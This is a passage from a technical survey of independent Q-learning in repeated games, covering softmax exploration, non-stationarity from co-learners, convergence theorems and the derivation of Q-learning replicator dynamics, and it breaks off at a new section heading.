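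But the same schedule also lowers the temperature too slowly. Even when the agent has estimated both machines correctly, it still has about a 6% chance of playing the worse one in round 1,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that under any schedule that only lowers the temperature, the agent either explores bad actions for too long or risks committing too early. They found a schedule that avoids both problems by holding the temperature constant for a long period and then dropping it suddenly, but the agent has to know the gap between the machines and the number of rounds in advance. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first phase would last about 120,000 rounds.

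Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that ordinary softmax is no more effective than epsilon-greedy selection at limiting regret. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) similarly calls both rules "undirected", since neither directs exploration to the actions the agent knows least about. Softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to each action's value and picking the action with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and T sets its size. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose making the noise for each action proportional to 1/√N_i, where N_i is the number of times the agent has played it. An action with 4 plays then gets five times as much noise as one with 100, and the agent no longer needs to know the gap or the number of rounds.

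There are some replies to this objection. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, prove that cooled softmax has close to the lowest possible regret when there are many machines and a fair number of them are nearly perfect, as when their success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent strays from the machine that looks best, it probably lands on another good one. This helps little in a game with two or three actions, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the rule can fail with few machines. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) reports that an agent can learn reliably with softmax probabilities if it adjusts them directly by following the gradient of its expected reward, though it is then no longer a Q-learner.

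For learners in games, a better reply is that the objection depends on the machines staying fixed. When partners change, old plays go out of date, so counting them can make an agent overconfident. At a constant T of 0.1, the unlucky agent in the example would retry the better machine about once in 150 plays and eventually correct its estimate, though the correction may be slow and the agent loses some reward for as long as it plays. For researchers who want to know how softmax learners behave, it doesn't matter much that a better-designed learner would earn more.

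### Evidence from people and monkeys

Some researchers use softmax because they think animals choose this way. Kianercy and Galstyan cite the monkey experiments mentioned earlier, by Lee and colleagues (2004) and Kim and colleagues (2009). They also cite Burke and colleagues (2010), who studied people learning by observation and found behaviour that seems to fit softmax selection.

Choices that are consistent with softmax are fairly weak evidence that a player uses it, and how weak depends on the game. At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both actions have the same expected reward, so a softmax player with accurate values shows heads half the time at any temperature. An epsilon-greedy player can also average one half if the ranking of its two values keeps switching. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to estimate the player's values round by round and check whether its choices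 shift gradually with the gap between those values, as under softmax, or abruptly when the ranking changes, as under epsilon-greedy. Kianercy and Galstyan note that most experiments have used games with a single equilibrium, where the temperature has little effect on the outcome. They suggest using coordination games such as the stag hunt, in which different temperatures produce clearly different behaviour.

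The evidence from neuroscience mostly concerns how Q-learners update their values, rather than how they select actions. Goll and colleagues mention studies in which dopamine signals track the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. This difference corresponds to r − Q_i, so the finding supports the update rule. An animal could update its values this way and still choose actions by a rule other than softmax.

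Softmax also may not describe human choice exactly, because it assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The rule goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed this principle in 1959. Suppose a commuter values the car and the bus equally and takes each half the time. If the bus company paints half its buses a different colour and the commuter treats the two colours as separate options, softmax predicts that the car's share will drop to a third. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time. Listing one action twice changes a softmax learner's choices in the same way, so its behaviour depends partly on how the modeller divides up the options.

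## Why other learners make the problem non-stationary

Watkins and Dayan proved that, under a few assumptions, a Q-learner alone in its environment eventually learns the correct values. Adding a second learner violates only some of those assumptions.

### What the single-agent guarantee requires

| Premise | When another agent is learning too |
|---|---|
| The average reward of an action depends only on the action and the state | Fails, because it also depends on the other agent's current strategy |
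| So do the chances of moving to each next state | Holds in a game with one state, but can fail in games with several |
| Rewards are bounded | Holds, because the payoff matrix is finite |
| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Holds in a game with one state under softmax selection at a constant temperature |
| The step sizes have an infinite sum, and their squares a finite one | Depends only on how the agent sets α |

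The step sizes are the values of α that the agent uses at successive plays of an action. With α = 1/n at the nth play, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the squares add up to about 1.64, so both conditions hold. The infinite sum lets the agent recover from any starting value. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1, the starting value would keep 29% of the weight forever. The finite sum of squares makes the effect of luck die out. A constant α violates the second condition, so the values keep fluctuating even when nothing else changes.

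With softmax selection, an agent keeps trying every action indefinitely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0, Q-values that start between 0 and 5 stay in that range, so at T = 1 an agent plays each action with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^5), or about once in 150 rounds.

The remaining premise, the first, still holds when a partner randomises with fixed probabilities. If the partner cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round, cooperating pays 2.7 on average and defecting pays 4.6, and the agent's values converge to these numbers if its step sizes meet the conditions. The partner's choices only add randomness to the rewards, like the payouts of a slot machine. If the probability keeps changing, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

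In their proof that Q-learning converges, Watkins and Dayan imagine that the agent writes each experience on a card and adds it to the top of a deck, whose bottom card holds the starting values. In a game with one state and γ = 0, a simple card game then gives the value of an action. A player goes down the deck from the top and, at each card for that action, tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. At the first heads, the player collects the reward on that card. If no toss lands heads, the player collects the starting value. The average winnings are exactly Q_i. In a fixed world, all the cards for an action come from the same source, so the average winnings approach the true average reward as the deck grows. When the partner learns, the cards in effect come from different games, and there may be no single average to approach.

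### The feedback loop

An agent's values set its strategy, and its strategy helps determine the rewards its partner gets for each action. Those rewards change the partner's values and therefore the partner's strategy. The agent's own actions then bring different rewards, and its values start to change again.

This matters more in some games than in others. The table shows an agent's expected rewards when its partner's probability of cooperating, or of playing heads, falls from 0.9 to 0.1. In Matching Pennies, the agent is the player who wins when the pennies match.

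| Game | Own action | Expected reward at 0.9 | Expected reward at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| | Defect | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Matching Pennies | Heads | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | Tails | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both rewards fall a lot, but defecting still has the higher reward. Its advantage shrinks from 1.9 to 1.1, so an agent with accurate values and T = 1 would cooperate 25% of the time instead of 13%. That change raises the partner's advantage for defecting from 1.13 to 1.25, which lowers the partner's cooperation from 24% to 22% once its values are accurate. A change of 12 percentage points in one agent therefore causes a change of only 2 in the other, so the loop dies down quickly.

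This calculation assumes that each agent's values are up to date, but they often are not. Suppose an agent last cooperated when its partner was cooperating with probability 0.9, and has recently defected only when that probability was 0.1. It values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.4, so it ranks cooperating first, although cooperating was never the better action. The false cooperation of epsilon-greedy learners comes from the same kind of mismatch. Goll and colleagues find that a high discount factor worsens the problem so much that the learners oscillate and never settle, even in this game.

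In Matching Pennies, the true ranking of the actions also reverses. If the matching agent mostly shows heads, the other agent learns to show tails. Tails is then better for the matching agent too, and when it switches, the other agent has a reason to return to heads.

Each agent also reacts late. Suppose the matching agent uses α = 0.1 and T = 0.1 and has accurate values for a partner that shows heads 90% of the time. It plays tails about once in 3,000 rounds. The partner now switches to showing heads 10% of the time. After 14 more plays of heads, the agent's value for heads has fallen on average from 0.9 to 0.28, but its value for tails is still 0.1, so it plays tails only about 14% of the time. By the time it has fully adapted, the partner may have changed its play again. These delayed adjustments may die out or turn into lasting cycles or chaos, depending on the game and on how much the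 agents explore.

### A moving target inside a fixed system

All of this describes the game from one agent's point of view. To an observer who can see every agent's values, the rules stay fixed.

Two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have four values between them. After the four rounds in the earlier example, agent 1 valued cooperating at 0.3 and defecting at 0.595, and agent 2 valued them at 0.27 and 0.19. At T = 1, agent 1 cooperates with probability 43% and agent 2 with probability 52%. The probability that both cooperate in the next round is 22%, and their values for cooperating would then rise to 0.57 and 0.543. The probability that both defect is 28%, and their values for defecting would then rise to 0.636 and 0.271. The other two outcomes work the same way. Anyone who knows the four values, α and T can calculate the probability of every possible next set of values, and the calculation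 is the same in round 5 as in round 5,000. If the agents lower α or T on a schedule, the calculation also depends on the round number, but the rules are still fixed.

Each agent's environment is therefore non-stationary, even though the agents together form a stationary system. Agent 1 can't use this because it doesn't see agent 2's values. A researcher who sees all the values can study the whole system as they would planets or chemical reactions, by working out where it goes from each starting point.

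*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) applies this view to learners in general, including those that use neural networks. It writes each agent's update as a function of the agent's own parameters and its experience, which depends partly on the other agents' parameters. The model includes randomness because predictions that average it away can differ from what particular agents do. Most mathematical work on Q-learning in games averages it away to get solvable equations for the agents' strategies.

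### What no learning rule can guarantee

Fixed learning rules don't guarantee that a system converges, let alone to a Nash equilibrium. Two theorems limit the prospects of finding a rule that always converges to one.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if changes in an agent's strategy can depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Without this restriction, convergence is easy, since the agents could work out the equilibrium from everyone's payoffs and move straight towards it. Hart and Mas-Colell consider games with only one Nash equilibrium and strategies that follow a smooth differential equation without randomness, and they require small deviations from the equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate. They prove that no uncoupled rule can meet these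 requirements in every such game, or even in every game close to certain examples. The proof doesn't assume that the agents are rational or even that they try to earn more.

In one example, three agents each have two actions. Agent 1 succeeds if its action differs from agent 2's, agent 2 if its action differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 if its action differs from agent 1's. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and in the only equilibrium every agent plays each action half the time. If the reward for one of agent 3's two ways of succeeding rises to 1.08, agent 3 is indifferent between its actions only when agent 1 plays its first action 52% of the time. That becomes agent 1's equilibrium strategy, while the other two agents still play each action half the time.

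Any rule that converges in the new game must leave agent 1 at 52% when the others are at 50%. Agent 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule ignores agent 3's payoffs, so agent 1 must also stay at 52% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. Its own rule therefore doesn't pull it back to equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two agents. For small deviations to die out in a smooth system, the agents' pulls on their own deviations must have a negative sum, but here the sum is zero.

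An independent Q-learner is uncoupled because it knows only its own rewards. But a softmax learner avoids the contradiction because it slightly misses the equilibrium. When its two actions give equal rewards, it moves to playing each with 50% probability, which is correct in the original game but not in the new one. It can therefore settle near a Nash equilibrium without contradicting the theorem.

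Hart and Mas-Colell list some things that uncoupled rules can still do. They can reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, where knowing one agent's payoffs gives a lot of information about the other's. They can stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, though they repeatedly move away from it. They can also reach correlated equilibria, in which the agents' choices may depend on each other as if they followed a common signal. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be certain of eventually reaching a pure Nash equilibrium in any game that has one.

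The second theorem allows the agents to know everything about the game. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) consider every continuous, deterministic rule that sets the agents' next strategies from their current ones alone. They ask whether any such rule has long-run states that are exactly the Nash equilibria. The long-run states include any state to which play could keep returning if nudged by arbitrarily small errors.

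No such rule exists for one variant of rock-paper-scissors, a game with two agents and three actions each. Its equilibria form a closed ring, while the space of all strategies is solid. If every starting point flowed smoothly onto the ring, the solid space would have to shrink to a shape with a hole. A continuous process can't do this because it would have to tear the space, just as one can't push a disc of dough out to its rim without making a hole in the middle.

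The result also holds for approximate equilibria, the strategies from which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no rule has exactly these strategies as its long-run states for any ε up to about 0.09. For a smaller ε, such as 0.03, the result also holds for all games with nearly the same payoffs.

The paper's abstract states that in some games, any rule must have starting points that do not lead to a Nash equilibrium, which is too strong if taken literally. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier theorem, point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a trivial rule, which picks one Nash equilibrium and moves straight towards it from everywhere, converges in every game. In the ring game, this rule fails the test of Milionis and colleagues only because it moves away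 from the other equilibria. The exact version of the theorem also needs a game with unusual coincidences among its payoffs, which almost all games lack.

The trivial rule requires somebody to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues prove that computing even one step of the rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium. The direction of the step gives a line on which the equilibrium lies, and they show how to find an equilibrium on a given line quickly. So if the agents could compute the step quickly, they could also find an equilibrium quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle rules out every convergent rule with steps that are easy to compute, even if the agents may take an enormous number of steps. They also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

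This conjecture is closer to Q-learning than the theorem about the ring, since the appeal of Q-learning is that each update takes almost no computation. But all these results concern guarantees for every game, so Q-learners may still settle in a particular game or in a large class of games.

### Learning at different speeds

Two agents can't remove the non-stationarity by both learning more slowly. If both halve their learning rate α, each takes about twice as long to correct its values, but its partner also takes twice as long to change. Their value estimates become less noisy but lag just as far behind the partner's current behavior.

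Having the agents learn at different speeds can help. If one agent learns much faster than the other, the fast agent has time to learn the right values because its partner hardly changes. The slow agent then faces a partner that has always finished adapting, so its rewards depend only on its own strategy. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025) present the theorem behind this idea, by Vivek Borkar, in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It requires the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one to shrink to zero. Step sizes of 1/t and 1/t^0.6 in round t satisfy this condition, and by round 10,000 the slow steps are about 40 times smaller than the fast ones.

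The theorem guarantees that the fast agent converges to its response to the slow agent, but the slow agent may still end up in a cycle. The agents also have to agree on who will be slow. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* that this agreement is itself a form of coordination, which independent learners are supposed to do without.

In their own method, each agent learns at both speeds. The method is for two-player zero-sum games with several states, where an action's value includes later rewards as well as the immediate one. Each agent keeps a value for every action in every state, and a separate estimate v of each state's value. After playing an action, it moves that action's value quickly towards r + γv, where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and v is the estimate for the state it has reached. It also slowly moves its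 estimate for each state it visits towards the average of the action values there, weighted by its current strategy. Ordinary Q-learning instead uses the highest action value in the next state, which changes as fast as the other action values.

Because the estimates v change slowly, the agents face almost the same zero-sum game each time they return to a state. Each agent is still adapting to the other within that game. The method works because simultaneous learning converges when the game is zero-sum, provided that the agents take larger steps for actions they rarely play. Sayin and colleagues prove that if both agents use the method, they converge to the Nash equilibrium, and that an agent whose opponent settles on some strategy learns the best response to it. The agents see only the current state and their own rewards. They don't need to observe the opponent's actions or know that the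 game is zero-sum.

This result is impressive given how little information it requires, but its restriction to two players with opposed interests is severe. The argument does not apply to the stag hunt, for example.

### Exploring together

Agents can also make the environment stationary by all keeping their strategies fixed for a long phase, so that the single-agent theorem applies during that phase. Each agent learns accurate values against the others' fixed strategies, and then all agents revise their strategies at once before the next phase.

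The phases have to be long because, at α = 0.1, an agent needs about 28 plays of an action to remove 95% of the error in its estimate of that action's value. If it plays the action in only 5% of rounds, this takes about 570 rounds. The agents also need a common clock, which Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, considers undesirable where agents are supposed to act fully independently.

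A more recent proposal, *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), goes further and coordinates the exploratory choices themselves. Each agent estimates the reward for each action when everyone plays it. After each round, it learns whether all the others chose the same action as it did, and it updates that action's value only if they did. The method is for symmetric games, in which all agents have the same actions and payoffs. When everyone plays the same action, an agent's reward depends only on that action and the state. The other agents therefore affect how often it updates but not the average it estimates, so the single-agent guarantee holds again.

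It is difficult to get all the agents to choose the same action. If five agents have eight actions each and make half their choices at random, they will all play a particular action that none of them currently favours about once in a million rounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have the agents agree beforehand on a random seed, a number that makes their random number generators produce the same sequence. During training, all the agents play the same random action in every round, and every round produces an update. After training, each agent plays the action with the highest value.

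Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this in a simulated fishery where agents choose each month how much to catch and the remaining fish double, up to a limit. With 5 agents and with 200, Kant-Q agents that had explored together using a shared seed kept fish in the lake for the full 12 months and caught 120 tons each. Independent Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. When five Kant-Q agents explored separately, the fish lasted 5.4 months on average, so the shared seed accounted for much of the difference.

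But with this method, an agent never learns what it would get by acting differently from the others, so it can't discover that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it learns to cooperate, which is not a Nash equilibrium, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it neither detects nor punishes an agent that always defects. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is 0 whenever both agents play the same action, so the method gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another or to mix them, and an opponent could easily exploit the resulting strategy.

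### How well plain independent learning does

Independent learners have few convergence guarantees without a remedy for non-stationarity. According to Chasparis, when Q-learners have no information beyond their own rewards, researchers have proved convergence to Nash equilibria only for two-player zero-sum games and two-player games where both agents share the same interests, and even these proofs are for a version that adjusts its step sizes to how often it plays each action.

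Independent learning has a better record in practice. Goll and colleagues are otherwise critical of it, but they note that people often use it because it adapts easily and copes with many agents, and that it can earn rewards comparable to those of much more sophisticated methods. The two simulated firms mentioned earlier came about as close to equilibrium with independent Q-learning as with Nash-Q. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that simulated Q-learners can settle even in groups of 200 if each interacts with only a few others. Earlier work in which every agent affected every other had reported failures with as few as five agents when they explored little.

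The collapse of the fishery mainly shows the effect of conflicting interests. Each agent gains by taking more fish while the others hold back, much as it gains by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Independent learners did badly in the fishery because they learned to pursue their own interests, and better estimates of the rewards from their own actions would not have prevented the collapse. The penalty game of Claus and Boutilier is a better example of harm from simultaneous learning, since the agents there missed the best outcome even though their interests were identical.

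A designer who controls all the agents can easily give them a common clock or a shared seed, and doing so is probably worthwhile in a game like that one. Agents with different owners may have no way to agree on a clock or seed, or no reason to keep the agreement.

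## From the update rule to an equation for strategies

Q-learners follow fixed rules, but their actions and rewards in any given round are random. Researchers remove this randomness by replacing the random rewards with their averages. The update rule then becomes a differential equation that describes how fast and in what direction each agent's strategy changes.

### The replicator equation

The method is easiest to see in a learner that has no action values. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) studies a model from 1950s psychology in which an agent adjusts its probabilities directly. In the simplest version, known as Cross learning, all rewards lie between 0 and 1. After playing action i and receiving r, the agent raises x_i by r(1 − x_i) and lowers the probability of every other action j by r x_j. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of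 playing heads, plays it and receives 0.6, its chance of playing heads in the next round rises to 80%.

The average change in x_i has two sources. With probability x_i the agent plays action i, which raises x_i by r_i(1 − x_i) on average. With probability x_j it plays another action j, which lowers x_i by r_j x_i on average. The total is

x_i r_i(1 − x_i) − Σ_{j≠i} x_j r_j x_i = x_i(r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j).

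If the agent takes only a tiny fraction of each step, its strategy hardly moves over hundreds of rounds and luck averages out. In the limit, the strategy follows

dx_i/dt = x_i(r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j).

Biologists call this the replicator equation. In biology, x_i is the share of a population made up of type i, and r_i is that type's fitness, meaning how fast it reproduces. A type's share grows when its fitness is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Suppose 10% of a population has a fitness of 3 and the rest has a fitness of 1. The average is 1.2, so the fitter type's share initially grows at 1.8 times its own size, or 18 percentage points, per unit of time. In a game, each agent's strategy corresponds to a separate population, and the fitness of an action depends on the other agents' strategies.

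Under this equation, the ratio x_i/x_j grows exponentially at the rate r_i − r_j. If there are only two actions and one has a reward 1 higher than the other, its probability takes about 9.2 units of time to rise from 0.01% to 50%. An action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward would be.

Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners, scaling each update to a thousandth of its full size. The learners' strategies closely followed the replicator equation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and Matching Pennies. Not every rule of this family necessarily matches the equation. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions for a match and show that when these conditions fail, a second effect appears, which they call probability matching.

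### Small steps for a Q-learner

A Q-learner's probabilities come from its action values, so the derivation has to start with the values. Suppose the agent updates them at intervals of length δt and uses a step of αδt each time:

Q_i(t + δt) = Q_i(t) + αδt(r_i − Q_i(t)).

Moving Q_i(t) to the left, dividing by δt and letting δt shrink to zero gives

dQ_i/dt = α(r_i − Q_i).

This line relies on three assumptions, one of which is that the steps are small. This assumption causes little error in the values. If the other agents keep their strategies fixed, the equation shrinks the gap between Q_i and r_i to 36.8% of its size in 10 units of time at α = 0.1, and ten ordinary updates shrink it to 34.9%. Strategies are more sensitive because softmax divides the values by T, so α must be small compared with T as well as with 1. A reward that exceeds the agent's estimate by 1 raises the log-odds of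 that action by α/T. For an agent with two actions and T = 0.1, one such reward raises the action's probability from 50% to 73% at α = 0.1, but only to 50.25% at α = 0.001.

Another assumption is that the actual reward for action i can be replaced by its expected value, r_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j. Sato and Crutchfield justify this by separating two timescales: the agents play many rounds before their strategies change noticeably, so the rewards average out while both strategies are practically constant. Sato and Crutchfield also assume that the agents randomise independently of each other. Otherwise, the other agent's choices in the rounds when this agent plays i might not have the frequencies y_j.

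The equation also assumes that the agent updates all its action values at the same rate α, however often it plays each action. Kianercy and Galstyan satisfy this assumption by letting the agent sample its actions during each interval, average the rewards for each one, and then update all the values together. The original algorithm, incremental Q-learning, updates only the value of the action just played. Goll and colleagues point out that the 2003 derivation for Q-learning implicitly relied on equal updating.

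### From values to probabilities

The next step is to turn the equation for values into one for probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule gives

ln x_i = Q_i/T − ln Σ_j exp(Q_j/T).

Now differentiate with respect to time, holding T constant. The left side becomes (dx_i/dt)/x_i, the growth rate of x_i. In the last term, each value Q_j contributes its own rate of change, multiplied by exp(Q_j/T) and divided by the sum of all the exponentials. That fraction is x_j, so

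(dx_i/dt)/x_i = (1/T)(dQ_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dQ_j/dt).

An action becomes more likely when its value rises faster than the average rate across all actions, with each action's rate weighted by its probability. Leonardos and Piliouras omit the weights from this line, as do Leonardos and colleagues, although the final equations in both papers are correct. Goll and colleagues omit them from the average reward in the finished equation. The weights are needed because if both values of a two-action agent rise at a rate of 1, its strategy should not change. With the weights, the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. Without them, it is 1 − 2 = −1 for each action, so both probabilities would fall, although they must add up to 1.

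Substituting α(r_i − Q_i) for dQ_i/dt gives

(dx_i/dt)/x_i = (α/T)[r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j − (Q_i − Σ_j x_j Q_j)].

The action values are still there, but the logarithm of the softmax rule also says that Q_i = T ln x_i + c, where c is the same for every action. Subtracting the weighted average removes c:

Q_i − Σ_j x_j Q_j = T(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j).

The factor α/T affects only the speed. Measuring time in units of T/α updates absorbs it and leaves the Q-learning dynamics,

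(dx_i/dt)/x_i = r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j − T(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j).

Every agent has one of these equations for each action. The equations of different agents are coupled because each agent's r_i depends on the strategies of the others.

The learning rate no longer appears in the equation. With T = 1, a unit of time is 10 updates at α = 0.1 and 100 updates at α = 0.01, and the strategies follow the same path in both cases. The learning rate can be removed for a whole group only if all its members have the same ratio α/T. Otherwise, α/T has to stay in each agent's equation. Kianercy and Galstyan allow two agents to have different temperatures but use the same time scale for both, which strictly requires their learning rates to differ in the same proportion.

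The discount factor drops out too, because with equal updating the future term is the same for every action and subtracting the average removes it. Equal updating is also why the equation contains no values. An agent with values of 101 and 100 would behave from then on exactly like one with values of 1 and 0.

A changing temperature would add another term to the equation. The log-odds of action 1 over action 2 are (Q_1 − Q_2)/T, so halving T doubles them even if the Q-values stay the same.

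### Selection and forgetting

The difference r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j gives the replicator equation again, and it moves probability towards actions with rewards above the agent's current average. The other term, for exploration, moves the probabilities towards equality. Suppose an agent plays two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, and their weighted average is −0.325. The exploration term is then −0.22T for the common action and +1.98T for the rare one. Multiplying each value by the action's probability gives a loss of 0.198T per unit of time for the common action and an equal gain for the rare one.

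Researchers usually call this the exploration term, but it comes from the −Q_i in the update, which makes the agent gradually forget old rewards. The term describes how this forgetting weakens the agent's preferences. If every reward suddenly became zero, all the values would decay towards zero, the gaps between them would close, and softmax would make the actions equally likely.

Sato and Crutchfield's version makes this clearer. Their agents use the update Q_i ← Q_i + r − αQ_i, in which the reward has full weight and α controls only how fast old rewards fade. In the notation used here, their equation is

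(dx_i/dt)/x_i = (1/T)(r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j) − α(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j).

If α is zero, the agents never forget, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation at any temperature. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm similarly obtain the replicator equation from agents that apply softmax to their cumulative payoffs. If α is above zero, the agents behave like ordinary Q-learners at a temperature of αT, as multiplying the equation by T shows. An agent with α = 0.01 and T = 1 explores as little as an ordinary Q-learner at T = 0.01, so a reader who carries parameter values from one version to the other can misjudge the amount of exploration by a factor of 100.

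Tuyls and colleagues used the standard update, in which α also multiplies the reward, so α sets the speed and T sets the balance between the two terms. *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics* ('t Hoen and Tuyls, 2004) repeats Tuyls and colleagues' interpretation of the two terms as selection and mutation, and compares selection to energy and mutation to entropy.

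The comparison with mutation is helpful but loose. Mutation can bring back a type that has died out, which this equation can't do. But softmax learners never drop an action completely, and exploration gives the rarest actions the highest growth rates, so in practice the result is similar.

Papers also define the temperature τ differently. 't Hoen and Tuyls multiply the values by τ, while Bloembergen and colleagues divide by it, so τ = 10 means T = 0.1 in the first paper and T = 10 in the second.

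### The log-odds form

With two actions, the equation becomes much simpler. Let x be the probability of action 1 and u = ln(x/(1 − x)) its log-odds. Subtracting the growth rate of action 2 from that of action 1 cancels both averages and leaves

du/dt = (r_1 − r_2) − Tu.

The payoff difference pushes the agent towards the better action. The term −Tu pulls the log-odds back towards zero, where both actions are equally likely. This pull is stronger when the log-odds are further from zero or the temperature is higher.

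For the games introduced earlier, the push depends only on y, the probability that the other agent plays its first action.

| Game | First action | Equation for the agent's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | du/dt = −(1 + y) − Tu |
| Stag hunt | Stag | du/dt = 5y − 2 − Tu |
| Matching Pennies, matching agent | Heads | du/dt = 2y − 1 − Tu |
| Matching Pennies, other agent | Heads | du/dt = 1 − 2y − Tu |

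In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the push is always towards defection. In the stag hunt, it changes sign at y = 2/5, the belief at which a hunter is indifferent between the two actions. In Matching Pennies, the two agents' pushes have opposite signs, so one agent moves towards the side its opponent favours, while the opponent moves away from the side the first agent favours.

One can check the Prisoner's Dilemma equation by updating the values directly. Two agents with α = 0.1 and T = 1 start with all values at zero, so each cooperates half the time. The expected rewards are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If both agents update both values using these averages, the values become 0.15 and 0.3, and softmax gives a cooperation probability of 46.3%. In the log-odds equation, du/dt starts at −1.5. One update is a tenth of a unit of time, so u moves to −0.15, which also gives 46.3%. The reward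 term is now slightly weaker, at −1.463, and the term that pulls u back towards zero is +0.15. The agents keep moving towards defection until the two terms cancel.

An agent with more than two actions needs one log-odds for each action after the first, u_k = ln(x_k/x_1), and each follows du_k/dt = (r_k − r_1) − Tu_k. Sato and Crutchfield use these variables partly because they make simulations numerically stable. A probability of 10^−20 might be lost in rounding, but if the first action's probability is near 1, the corresponding log-odds is about −46, which a computer handles easily. Kianercy and Galstyan divide the two-action equation by T to get du/dt = (r_1 − r_2)/T − u. This changes the unit of time to 1/α updates but doesn't change the paths the strategies follow.

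### A game that pays for entropy

The modified game of Leonardos and Piliouras, mentioned earlier, moves the exploration term into the payoffs. In that game, an agent receives

Σ_i x_i r_i + T H(x),

its expected reward plus T times the entropy of its strategy. Adding a little weight to action i changes this payoff at the rate r_i − T ln x_i − T. If this rate takes the place of r_i in the replicator equation, the constant −T cancels against the average, and the result is

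(dx_i/dt)/x_i = r_i − T ln x_i − Σ_j x_j(r_j − T ln x_j),

which is the equation for Q-learning. A Q-learner therefore follows the plain replicator equation in a game that pays a bonus of −T ln x_i for playing action i. At T = 1, an action that the agent plays 90% of the time carries a bonus of 0.11, and one that it plays 10% of the time carries a bonus of 2.30. The common action has to pay about 2.2 more than the rare one for the agent to keep those proportions. This is a game only in an extended sense, because the payoff of an action now depends on how often the agent itself plays it.

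The proof that regret in this game stays bounded is short. Take any fixed strategy p and follow the quantity Σ_i p_i ln x_i as the agent learns. By the equation above, it changes at the rate

Σ_i p_i r_i − T Σ_i p_i ln x_i − [Σ_i x_i r_i + T H(x)].

The square bracket is the agent's own modified payoff. The two terms before it add up to at least the modified payoff of p, because −Σ_i p_i ln x_i is never smaller than the entropy of p. So the sum Σ_i p_i ln x_i rises at least as fast as the agent's regret towards p accumulates. The sum can't rise above zero, because logarithms of probabilities are never positive. The total regret can therefore never exceed −Σ_i p_i ln x_i(0), which is how far the sum starts below zero.

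For an agent that starts with n equally likely actions, this limit is ln n, which is 0.69 for two actions and 2.30 for ten. It is higher for an agent with a strong initial bias, such as 6.9 if the action that turns out best started with a probability of 0.1%. These figures use the rescaled clock, so the total in ordinary rewards is T/α times as large. With two actions, T = 1 and α = 0.01, the total is 69 units of reward over a game of any length.

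This result is strong in that it holds however the other agents behave, whether they are Q-learners or are trying to make this agent do badly. But the bound covers only the modified game. In the original game, regret towards a single action can keep growing, by up to T times the agent's entropy per round. Entropy is at most ln n, so with two actions the long-run average is at most 0.069 per round at T = 0.1 and 0.69 at T = 1. The guarantee is useful at the lower temperature but is of little use at the higher one in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the advantage of defecting is only between 1 and 2.

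Leonardos and Piliouras infer that average play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of the modified game, which are approximate equilibria of the original game if exploration is low. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents' choices may be correlated, but no agent would gain on average by committing in advance to a single action. This conclusion is only about play averaged over time, so the strategies themselves may keep cycling.

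Low regret also doesn't mean that the agents do well. Regret compares an agent's earnings with what a fixed strategy would have earned against the others' actual choices, ignoring how they would have responded to that strategy. Two agents that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no regret in the original game, although both would earn more by cooperating.

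## Where learners come to rest

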